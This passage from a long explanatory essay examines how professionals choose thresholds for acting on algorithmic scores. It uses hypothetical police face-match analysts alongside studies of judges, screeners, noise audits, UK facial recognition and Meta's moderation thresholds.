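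Public pressure can change how high a score professionals need before they act. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### A score with advice attached

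A recommendation can affect decisions separately from the score behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) also reports that judges' bail decisions changed when recommendations appeared, even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

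Albright attributes this to a recommendation changing what a judge personally risks by making certain decisions. A judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who goes on to offend if the algorithm advised release, even though the harm to the public is the same. If the unit's program printed "probable match" beside a score of 0.72, Ruth and Karim might both act more readily for the same reason. Whoever chose that wording would then have lowered their thresholds without consulting them.

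### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Call screeners at American child-abuse hotlines decide whether a phone report should lead to a home visit from a social worker, and some see a risk score while they decide. *A case for humans-in-the-loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined what screeners did when that score was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, reports that screeners in that study were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

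This suggests that at least some screeners combined the score with other evidence, because someone who applied a fixed cut-off to the score alone would have followed a wrong score as readily as a right one. But a group result can't show whether some screeners need a higher probability of harm than others before sending a social worker.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes two further difficulties in comparing individual screeners. First, calls don't reach screeners at random, since those who work nights or weekends may hear very different reports. Second, the score estimates the chance that the child will end up in foster care, whereas the screener has to decide whether the child is at risk. A visit can help a family that would never have lost the child. A screener who sends a social worker despite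 a low score may therefore have an ordinary threshold for harm, and a visit that makes the child safer can look like a false alarm in the records.

Discretion can reduce or increase unfairness. Lee and colleagues cite a study of screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation was 20% under the algorithm alone, and the screeners' judgments narrowed it to 9%. Lee and colleagues also cite a paper by Albright on Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Ruth and Karim could likewise have the same average threshold but apply it differently to different people, and their overall rates would not show this.

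### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether experts' decisions depend on which score they happen to see. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university, they built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. Their AUCs were within about 0.01 of each other. Each model produced a whole-number score from 1 to 10, showing which tenth of the pool the applicant fell in.

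The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across the whole pool. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material, and the university used the scores to direct their attention, not as a cut-off.

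Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. Nor did the effect grow steadily with the gap between the scores. At a gap of three points, applicants did better when officers saw the higher score, but at a gap of five they did worse. (These comparisons use the admission rates in the paper's table, because half of the signs printed beside them are reversed.)

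Lee and colleagues say the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. With an admission rate of about 4%, a one-point increase would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. So the experiment is good evidence that officers didn't simply follow the number, but weaker evidence that the number made no difference.

The effect may have been small because officers ignored the score, or because they used it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They do argue that the scores informed decisions, because applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. But a model trained to predict officers' decisions would produce that pattern even if no officer looked at its scores.

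The bail judges reacted much more strongly to the algorithm than the admissions officers did to the signal they received. The judges' release rates fell sharply at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detain. They received explicit advice on a yes-or-no decision, whereas the admissions officers received a rough signal among many documents. Ruth's position depends on the match. She has tickets and phone records for the driver in the café, so a score of 0.60 instead of 0.72 should hardly matter. She has a blurred image and little else for the dealer in the terminal, so the choice of program could determine whether she acts.

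The experiment measured an average across all officers, so it can't show whether they differed. If some had followed the score and others had reacted against it, the average could still have been close to zero.

### Applying the method to analysts

A police unit could borrow the judges design by using a rota to decide who looks at each match first. Without a rota, certain kinds of match will tend to go to certain analysts. Ruth knows the dealer, so colleagues may pass her everything that concerns him, and her action rate would then partly reflect his habits.

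The unit would also need many matches. The radiologists read almost 1,500 X-rays each on average, and Chan and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 100. With only 100 matches each, Karim could expect about three misses and the less skilled Ruth about six, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Analysts in a large fraud department or security centre might handle enough similar alerts, but two detectives on one smuggling case would not.

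Analysts seldom hear about their misses, while radiologists seldom hear about their false alarms, so the same arithmetic applies in reverse. In the earlier table, Karim finds 168 true matches and the less skilled Ruth finds 138. If a rota has given them about the same number of true matches, Ruth must have missed about 30 more than Karim, even if nobody has discovered any of the misses. Because she also acted on more matches than he did, the unit would know that skill explains at least part of the difference.

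This requires finding out afterwards what was true, which isn't possible in every case. The unit can confirm a stolen car from its chassis number, but it may never establish whether the man at the terminal was the dealer. College admissions decisions have no true answer, so Lee and colleagues measured only whether decisions changed, not whether they improved.

The method works best when a decision has similar stakes each time. Chan and colleagues could use a single ratio to describe how each radiologist weighed the two errors because she was deciding about the same disease and treatment each time. The stakes of Ruth's decisions vary with the action and with the match's criticality, which can change whenever she confirms another match. The unit would have to compare its analysts on one kind of action and on matches of similar criticality, which would leave fewer matches to compare.

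The law also gives the bail judges a narrower task than most analysts have. They must release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and may consider only factors relevant to that risk. This lets researchers check their decisions against a defined outcome. A police unit may want arrests, recovered cars, intelligence about the wider ring and no harm to innocent people, without having agreed how to rank them. If Ruth's record looked worse than Karim's on arrests, she could reasonably reply that she had been pursuing a different goal.

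## What differing thresholds do to a team

Suppose Ruth and Karim have the same goals and skill, and know nothing about a match except its score. Ruth enters a match in the case file as a probable identification if it scores at least 0.65, while Karim requires at least 0.85. They therefore disagree only on matches that score at least 0.65 but less than 0.85. The terminal match, at 0.72, goes into the file only if Ruth handles it.

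### How much is lost

In this example, the program is calibrated, its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a wrong entry is again three times as bad as a missing one (C = 3, M = 1), so the best threshold, C/(C + M), is 0.75. The table shows the results for 1,000 matches at each threshold.

| Threshold | Matches entered | False alarms | Misses | Average loss per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (Ruth) | 350 | 61 | 211 | 0.395 |
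| 0.75 (best) | 250 | 31 | 281 | 0.375 |
| 0.85 (Karim) | 150 | 11 | 361 | 0.395 |

Ruth and Karim treat 200 of the matches (20%) differently. Yet each loses only 0.02 more per match than 0.375, the lowest loss possible with these scores.

The extra loss is small because entering a match and leaving it out have similar expected losses near the best threshold. At a score of 0.70, for example, the expected loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from entering a match and 0.7 from leaving it out, so the wrong choice adds 0.2. In general, a wrong choice adds (C + M) times the distance between the score and the best threshold. Ruth makes the wrong choice for matches scored from 0.65 to 0.75, which are a tenth of all matches. Her average extra loss on these is 0.2, or 0.02 per match overall.

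If her threshold were twice as far from the best one, she would make twice as many wrong choices and each would cost twice as much on average. The loss therefore grows with the square of the error. For evenly spread scores:

extra loss per match = (C + M)/2 × (threshold − best threshold)²

Analysts with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.95 would disagree on 40% of matches, twice as many as Ruth and Karim. Each would lose an extra 0.08 per match, which is four times the extra loss for Ruth or Karim and about a fifth of the minimum loss.

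Real scores often cluster, which can greatly change these results. In the next table, the thresholds stay at 0.65 and 0.85, but the number of matches between them varies.

| Matches scored between the thresholds | Treated differently | Ruth's extra loss | Karim's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth, spread evenly | 20% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Half, all at 0.70 | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
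| Half, all at 0.75 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Half, all at 0.80 | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |

With half the matches at 0.75, the two analysts disagree very often, but neither loses anything as a result. With half at 0.70, Ruth loses five times as much as she did with evenly spread scores, and Karim loses nothing. Clustering can also make a tiny gap between thresholds matter, because analysts with thresholds of 0.69 and 0.71 would disagree on every match at 0.70. This could realistically happen with a score like the language model's self-score described earlier, which took only eight distinct values.

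A unit can find out how often its analysts would disagree by counting the past matches that scored between their thresholds. It can work out the loss only if it also knows how often matches at those scores were true.

### Costs that the average leaves out

The average loss doesn't show which people are harmed. Of the 200 matches that Ruth and Karim treat differently, 50 are false. If the two work equal shifts and matches arrive at random, Ruth will enter about 25 of these innocent people in the file, while the rest stay out because Karim was on duty. The unit makes 36 false entries per 1,000 matches, only slightly more than the 31 it would make if both used 0.75. But two people with the same score can be treated differently only because different analysts were on duty. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, compares this to a lottery, as when an asylum claim depends largely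 on which judge hears it.

Many legal writers think justice itself requires treating like cases alike, though they don't consider the requirement absolute. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) points out that two judges who decide apparently identical cases differently aren't always being inconsistent, since one may have noticed a relevant detail that the other overlooked. Ruth has this defence if she enters a match because of her customs note, which makes the cases different, but not if she enters it only because her threshold is lower.

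Inconsistency can also drive customers away. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer moved to a competitor. People in police files seldom get to compare two decisions about themselves, so a police unit is less likely to hear about its inconsistencies.

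The unit's records also become harder to use. About 82% of Ruth's entries are correct, compared with about 92% of Karim's, but both carry the label "probable identification". If Karim covers all of Ruth's shifts for a month, the unit goes from 250 entries per 1,000 matches to 150, and a supervisor might conclude that the ring had become less active. The storyline can also depend on who is on duty. If the terminal camera picks up the dealer on five different days, with a score of about 0.8 each time, Ruth would record five sightings at the port and Karim would record none.

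If the unit verifies only the matches it enters, its figures leave out Karim's 361 misses and Ruth's 211. Karim's higher success rate then makes him look like the better analyst, although he has the same skill as Ruth and loses just as much. A supervisor who rewarded success rates would encourage everyone to raise their thresholds. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 97% of entries would be correct, but the extra loss would be four times Ruth's or Karim's.

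Karim's verified entries also provide no information about matches below 0.85. If the program's scores were too low, so that 95% of matches at 0.80 were true, Ruth would find out because she acts on such matches, but Karim never would. In this respect the unit benefits from their disagreement, provided that matches are assigned to her at random. But it could learn the same thing by verifying a random sample of the matches that either analyst set aside, which would also cover scores below 0.65.

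### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman, management professor Olivier Sibony and law professor Cass Sunstein wrote about this kind of variation in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, and the book distinguishes several forms of it.

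Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, such as when one judge is stricter overall than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. In Sunstein's example, one judge is reluctant to award benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and a colleague has the opposite tendency. The two could be equally strict on average. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, for instance because of tiredness or mood.

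*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article about radiation treatment for cancer, gives the book's formula for combining them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total noise, and pattern noise includes occasion noise. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, the rest of pattern noise is "stable" because it comes from lasting differences in how people weigh the features of a case.

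An analyst whose threshold is always lower than a colleague's creates level noise, assuming the unit wants them to use the same one. If Ruth accepts lower scores for car dealers than for freight clerks and Karim does the reverse, their difference is stable pattern noise. If Ruth accepts 0.65 on Mondays but wants 0.85 on Fridays, her inconsistency is occasion noise.

The formula can mislead when decisions are yes or no. If each entry counts as 1 and each omission as 0, Ruth's average is 0.35 and Karim's is 0.15, so level noise, the standard deviation of the two averages, is 0.1. On the fifth of matches where they disagree, the standard deviation between a 1 and a 0 is 0.5, and on the rest it is zero, which gives a mean square of 0.05 and a system noise of about 0.22. The formula then puts pattern noise at 0.2, twice the level noise, although neither analyst favours any kind of case. This happens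 because a constant difference in strictness affects only the matches that score between the two thresholds, so in the arithmetic it looks like a difference over particular cases. A unit therefore has to look at which scores its analysts disagree about, as well as at the totals.

### How a noise audit would work

In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do the same job and compares their answers. Kahneman says in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that nobody has to know the correct answer, because the audit measures only how much the judgments vary. A noise audit would suit Ruth and Karim's unit, which can't confirm every match.

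Managers tend to underestimate how much their staff's judgments differ. Nesterak reports that insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%. At an investment firm, analysts who valued a company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average, according to Sibony in McKinsey Quarterly. These percentages measure differences between amounts, so they don't show how often analysts would disagree on a yes-or-no decision.

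Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, adapt the audit to yes-or-no answers. They put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each case, and measure level noise as the standard deviation of the row averages. They first define pattern noise as the standard deviation of the column averages, but point out that this can be large even when everyone agrees. If all the judges say yes to the same 60 cases out of 100 and no to the rest, it is 0.49. Their alternative takes the standard deviation of the answers to each case, then measures how much those standard deviations vary between cases. This is zero when everyone agrees, but also when the judges split evenly on every case.

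A police unit could avoid both formulas by counting disagreements and reversals. It might pick 200 old matches with evenly spread scores and give Ruth and Karim identical files on each. They would decide separately whether to enter each match as a probable identification. Some weeks later, the unit would slip 100 of the matches back into each analyst's ordinary queue. The results might look like this:

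| Measurement | Result | Type of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matches entered | Ruth 35%, Karim 15% | Level |
| Repeated matches on which the analyst reversed her or his own decision | 10% each | Occasion |
| Shared matches on which the two analysts disagreed | 30% | All types together |
| Disagreements minus reversals | 20% | Lasting differences: level and stable pattern |

The subtraction works because two analysts with identical habits would disagree about as often as each reversed their own decisions. Anything above that rate comes from lasting differences between them. The unit would look at the scores to find out whether different thresholds explain the remaining 20%. They do if Ruth usually enters matches between 0.65 and 0.85 and Karim usually doesn't, whoever is in the picture. If one of them enters more dealers and the other more clerks at the same scores, the cause is stable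 pattern noise.

The repeats have to be numerous and hard to recognise. With 20 repeats and two reversals, an analyst's long-run reversal rate could be from about 1% to 32%. With 100 repeats and ten reversals, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%. An analyst who remembers a face may repeat her earlier answer, which would make her look steadier than she is.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 fingerprint examiners took a test of this kind. Each re-examined 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite answer. The examiners saw no confidence scores, but comparing two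 prints by eye is much like comparing two faces. If trained examiners change about one decision in ten, a unit shouldn't assume that a single disagreement between Ruth and Karim reflects a lasting difference.

### Machine advice and paired comparisons

An audit measures noise but does not reduce it. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of bringing people's judgments closer together. They asked 643 members of the American public to estimate the prices of 30 flats on New York's Upper West Side from basic facts such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Participants first practised on ten other flats, seeing the actual price after each guess. After estimating all 30 prices, they reviewed their answers in one of five randomly assigned ways.

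One group looked at the flats again one at a time, without help. Another did the same but also saw a statistical model's predicted price for each flat. The other three groups reviewed 15 pairs of flats, with both of their own estimates on screen. For one of these groups, the researchers picked the pairs at random. For the other two, an algorithm picked pairs that the participant had ordered differently from how most people would. The researchers told only one of those two groups that most people would disagree with their order.

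The algorithm looked for conflicts with the majority view, not for people contradicting themselves. It had learned that view from 800 other people who compared pairs of flats. It predicted the majority view correctly 98.4% of the time, and its ordering matched the actual prices 88.5% of the time.

| Type of review | Estimates changed | Average move towards the actual price | Average move towards the group's average estimate |
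|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Pairs that conflicted with the majority | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| The same, with the conflict pointed out | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

Seeing the model's price improved accuracy and agreement by far the most. Reviewing pairs that conflicted with the majority also improved both, but much less, and telling people about the conflict made no significant difference. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people may have been able to guess the majority's view just by seeing the two flats together. Reviewing without help and comparing random pairs did not significantly improve accuracy or agreement.

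Part of the gap between the methods comes from coverage. The model gave advice on all 30 flats, but the paired reviews left some out. For the reviewed flats, people changed 69% of their estimates when the pairs conflicted with the majority, and 74% when they also learned of the conflict. The three successful methods each cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about five percentage points. So the paired reviews improved people's rankings about as much as the model did, but did far less to bring their prices onto the same scale.

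That distinction limits how much paired comparisons could help Ruth and Karim. The program already ranks the matches for them, and they disagree about how high a score must be before they act. They could agree that one match is more convincing than another and still want different scores before entering either. Even advice that brought their probabilities together would not resolve that disagreement. The participants in the experiment were members of the public who knew little about the market, and they did not have to set a threshold or weigh the consequences of errors. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that professionals may gain less from the advice.

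### Agreement is not accuracy

In the flats experiment, agreement and accuracy rose together because the advice was good. People who move towards the same number agree more, even if the number is wrong. If everyone had followed a model that set every price $500,000 too high, they would have agreed closely and been badly wrong. Poor advice can also fail to produce agreement. In a pilot study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on predicting reoffending, advice that was right only 58% of the time had no significant effect on consistency. It increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, typically by leading some people to abandon correct answers.

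The same goes for thresholds. If Ruth and Karim both moved to 0.50, they would never disagree, and an audit would find no level noise. But each would lose an extra 0.125 per match, about six times as much as when they disagreed on a fifth of them. Kahneman's equation for overall error, which Nesterak quotes, separates the two problems: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error. The extra loss from thresholds follows the same pattern. With evenly spread scores, the average for a team is:

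extra loss per match = (C + M)/2 × (bias² + noise²)

Bias is the distance between the team's average threshold and the best one, and noise is the standard deviation of its members' thresholds. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, Ruth and Karim have no bias and a noise of 0.1. With thresholds of 0.50 each, they have no noise and a bias of 0.25. A noise audit would detect only the noise. To detect bias, the unit has to agree on how serious each kind of error is and find out how often its matches are true.

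Agreement can still be a sign of accuracy. Greene and colleagues mention several judges who decide similar cases in similar ways. But their agreement is good evidence only if they decided independently. Two analysts who learned the job from the same supervisor may have picked up the same bad threshold.

### Pooling judgments before acting

Varied judgments can be useful if a team combines them before anyone acts. Suppose a third analyst has a threshold of 0.75 and all three vote on each match. A majority then favours entering a match if its score is 0.75 or above, which is the best threshold, even though Ruth's own threshold is too low and Karim's is too high. But if any one analyst can enter a match alone, the team's threshold is Ruth's 0.65, and if all three must agree, it is Karim's 0.85. The voting rule therefore sets the team's threshold, perhaps without the team realising it.

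Pooling also helps when analysts misjudge the evidence in different ways. If each analyst's estimate of a probability is typically off by 0.1, and their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of four estimates is typically off by only 0.05. Averaging does not reduce an error they all share, such as taking a miscalibrated score at face value.

If analysts know different facts, sharing those facts is better than averaging their estimates. Suppose Ruth and Karim each hold a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds on the terminal match. Either piece alone raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.84, so the average of their estimates is also 0.84. Using both pieces raises it to 0.91, just above the 0.9 needed to state in a report that the dealer met the clerk. Kahneman makes the related point in his interview with Nesterak that when an organisation brings together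 people with different expertise to make partial judgments, it doesn't want those judgments to be identical.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony warns that if the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else gradually converges on it. Ruth and Karim should therefore write down their probabilities and reasons before they talk. Discussion afterwards may not bring their estimates closer. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes seven experts who estimated the disease risks of releasing captive-bred birds, using a procedure that included discussion. Between the first and second rounds of estimates, their disagreement grew on nine of the twenty quantities, shrank on seven and stayed the same on four. The average estimates may still have improved, even where the experts still disagreed.

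Having two analysts judge every match would double the work, and McKinsey Quarterly quotes Sibony as saying that reducing noise isn't always worth the cost. The unit could avoid most of that extra work by pooling judgments only on matches that score between its analysts' thresholds, where the outcome would otherwise depend on who was on shift. If scores are evenly spread, that is one match in five for Ruth and Karim. If that is still too many, they should start with matches the storyline depends on, like the one at the terminal, and let whoever is on duty decide about the driver in the café.

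## Fixed or context-sensitive thresholds

Ruth and Karim's unit could end many of its disagreements by setting a fixed threshold, such as requiring a match to score at least 0.75 before anyone enters it in the case file. Or it could use a context-sensitive threshold, where the required score changes with the stakes, the action or the other evidence. The unit doesn't have to leave that choice to each analyst. A manager can write down one score for requesting a passenger list and another for stating something in a report, and expect everyone to use them.

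The case for a fixed threshold is that it treats everyone equally, is easy to audit, and helps stop people from adjusting it to fit what they hope is true. It also avoids relying on people to set their own thresholds, which they have a record of doing poorly.

### Equal treatment

Under a fixed threshold, nobody ends up in the file merely because Ruth was on duty instead of Karim. But two people with the same score may not face the same risk of error. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police software, a threshold of 0.80 produced a false match in 5.5% of searches for Black people who weren't in the file, compared with 0.04% for white people. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches, but the program found 98% of the true matches for Asian people, compared with 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

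A false match puts at risk the people whose custody photographs are in the database. When the testers weighted searches for each group equally, adding a threshold of 0.70 raised Black women's share of the top false candidates from 20% to 37% and lowered white men's share from 13% to 4%. The threshold still reduced the number of false matches for every group.

Police could even out the false matches by setting a separate threshold for each group, but they would then be holding people to different standards by race and sex, often after guessing both from a photograph. Better software is a more attractive solution. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says the program chosen for a new national service showed no significant difference between groups over a wide range of thresholds.

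At a fixed threshold, the risk of a false match also rises with the number of photographs the program searches. Computer Weekly reports that software for scanning live crowds, kept at the same setting, falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. The test of the custody-photograph software used about 180,000 images, but the real database holds about 19 million. If false matches increased in proportion there too, about a fifth of searches for people not in the database would return a false match at a threshold of 0.85, instead of 0.2%. This is a rough extrapolation from one program to another.

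Equal treatment requires the same decision when the evidence and the consequences are the same. A written context-sensitive rule can achieve this as well as a fixed threshold can, but private thresholds that differ between analysts can't.

### Auditing

A supervisor can audit a fixed threshold by searching the file for entries below 0.75, but only if someone discloses the threshold and someone runs the search. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say what threshold the national database uses. Outsiders can make a rough guess of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software found over 99% of the people who were in the test file, and in the published results only thresholds in that range did so.

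The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the software's bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

Forces must also audit 1% of their face-search records, but a simple rule doesn't help much when many forces don't do the audits or don't fully report them. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, only two forces in England and Wales audited the required number, and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

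An auditor can check a context-sensitive threshold too, if analysts record the action they took, the stakes and their other evidence. That takes longer, and some of the entries will be matters of opinion. But auditing a fixed threshold shows only whether staff obeyed it. To find out whether 0.75 was a good choice, the unit still has to discuss the consequences of errors and verify old matches.

### Pressure to move the number

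An analyst who has spent months pursuing the dealer may want the terminal match to be right. If she can choose a threshold for each match, she may accept weaker evidence against him than in his favour, perhaps without noticing. A fixed threshold prevents this, but it doesn't restrain the people who control it.

Britain's police chiefs, for example, raised the national database's threshold because of the software's bias, then lowered it when forces complained about lost leads. Their council's documents say the increase significantly reduced the bias but badly affected "operational effectiveness". Wilding and Boffey say the reversal came the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, says the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold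 later that month.

The lost leads must have been noticeable. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, counts 252,798 searches of this kind in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, when the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, nearly 9,000 more searches a month would have returned none.

It is harder to say how many of those matches were true. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches, so almost all the results lost in a three-quarters fall would have been false matches. This may not hold for blurred stills from street cameras. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

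Forces noticed the missing leads at once, while people wrongly listed as candidates usually had no way of knowing. A manager who responds to complaints will therefore tend to lower the threshold. A unit that wants a fixed threshold should also have a fixed procedure for changing it. For example, it could require that any change first be tested on old matches known to be right or wrong, to estimate the extra misses and false alarms.

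### Poor judgment of thresholds

In Botzer and colleagues' experiments, students barely adjusted their thresholds when the penalties for errors changed, even though the penalties were shown on the screen. Police officers may be no better prepared. A face match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on the technology in the past year. The inspectors found that less experienced investigators understood the technology's limitations less well, and these investigators are also more likely to request searches. Full discretion over thresholds would therefore leave many decisions to the people least prepared to make them.

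This is a good reason for the unit to calculate thresholds instead of asking each analyst to pick one, but not for it to calculate only one. In the simulations of radiologists described earlier, a single cut-off for people of different skill left patients worse off. And if a manager picks a bad number, every analyst makes the same mistake, with no disagreement to draw attention to it.

### Different stakes and different actions

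One argument for context-sensitive thresholds is that the best threshold depends on the consequences of error, which vary. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of the 535 members of Congress, and got 28 false matches. In its reply, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Amazon said that the default threshold of 80% suited many general uses but recommended 99% for public safety. It contrasted identifying an item of food with deciding whether a face match should lead the police to consider action.

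Amazon was surely right that one threshold can't suit both uses. But it chose the default itself and only recommended 99% for police work. A police force that kept the default would have been using a threshold that Amazon considered wrong for that work. Amazon also said that agencies should treat a match as one input among several, so it did not mean a 99% score to be enough for an arrest.

The same problem exists within one unit. In the earlier example, the best threshold for the terminal match was 0.1 for requesting a passenger list and 0.9 for stating in a report that the dealer met the clerk. If the manager imposes 0.5 for both, and scores are calibrated and evenly spread, the average loss per match rises from 0.45 to 1.25 for each action. The unit would miss many good leads and put many doubtful statements in its reports.

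Any fixed threshold implies an opinion about the stakes, even if the manager has never considered them. A threshold of 0.75, for example, is right only if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. Defenders of a fixed threshold may still object that stakes are a matter of opinion, so a rule that depends on them will reproduce the old disagreements. That is a fair objection to deciding the stakes afresh for every match.

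### Evidence outside the model

A fixed score threshold doesn't account for information that analysts have and the model lacks, such as Ruth's customs note or the existence of the dealer's lookalike brother. If Karim had a match at 0.80, he would have to enter it under a threshold of 0.75, although the brother's existence lowers its probability to 0.67.

The unit can avoid this by fixing the all-evidence threshold at 0.75 and letting the required score vary with what each analyst knows. This keeps a common standard but relies on analysts to judge their own evidence.

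That judgment may be unreliable. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm despite seeing facts it lacked, although child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Human judgment can therefore improve on a score, but an organisation shouldn't assume that it does. It has to compare the results of overrides with what would have happened without them, which is possible only if it eventually learns which items were true.

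### Meta's thresholds during the Gaza war

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to score how likely comments are to be hostile, and hides those that score above a threshold. Its changes in October 2023 show the appeal and the danger of adjusting the threshold in response to events. After the Hamas attack on 7 October, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, violent content increased and comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold. Meta cut the threshold from 80% to 40%.

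A Meta manager said hostile comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague, reports that the company then tightened its filters again, but only there, and that this drew many objections on an internal forum for Muslim employees. The confidence threshold for the Palestinian market was now 25%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

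A lower score threshold can be reasonable when hostile comments become more common, because a comment with a given score is then more likely to be hostile. Suppose the scores were well calibrated before the attack and Meta wanted to keep hiding only comments with at least an 80% chance of being hostile. Cutting the threshold to 40% would be right if the ratio of hostile to harmless comments had risen sixfold, while cutting it to 25% would require a twelvefold rise. The reported surge might justify a threshold of 40% if it consisted mostly of hostile comments, but it is less likely to justify 25%.

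Meta may instead have changed its view of how bad each mistake is. An 80% threshold implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving up a hostile one, while a 25% threshold implies that it is only a third as bad. A company could defend that change during a war, when threats may be more dangerous. But people also have more need to speak about what is happening to them during a war, which makes hiding a harmless comment worse.

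The effects of the lower thresholds are hard to measure. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that Meta acknowledged hiding some comments containing the Palestinian flag emoji in contexts it considered offensive. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of censorship from more than 60 countries, but says they aren't necessarily representative. From these cases, we can't tell how many resulted from the lower thresholds, or how many threats the filters stopped.

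According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the company tried to soften some of the consequences by withholding the "strikes" that certain automatic removals would normally add towards an account's suspension. This reduced the harm from false alarms. But Meta had intended its lower thresholds to be temporary, and the board found that it still hadn't restored the usual ones by 11 December, more than two months after the attack. An emergency threshold needs an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to extend it.

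Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would remove posts only at a much higher confidence level. He accepted that they would catch less harmful material. He gave no numbers, so users couldn't tell how the company now weighed removing harmless posts against missing harmful ones.

### Who owns the threshold

In these cases a software company, a council of police chiefs and a social network each set a threshold that mainly affected other people. Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough. She should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch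 of belt buckles is sound.

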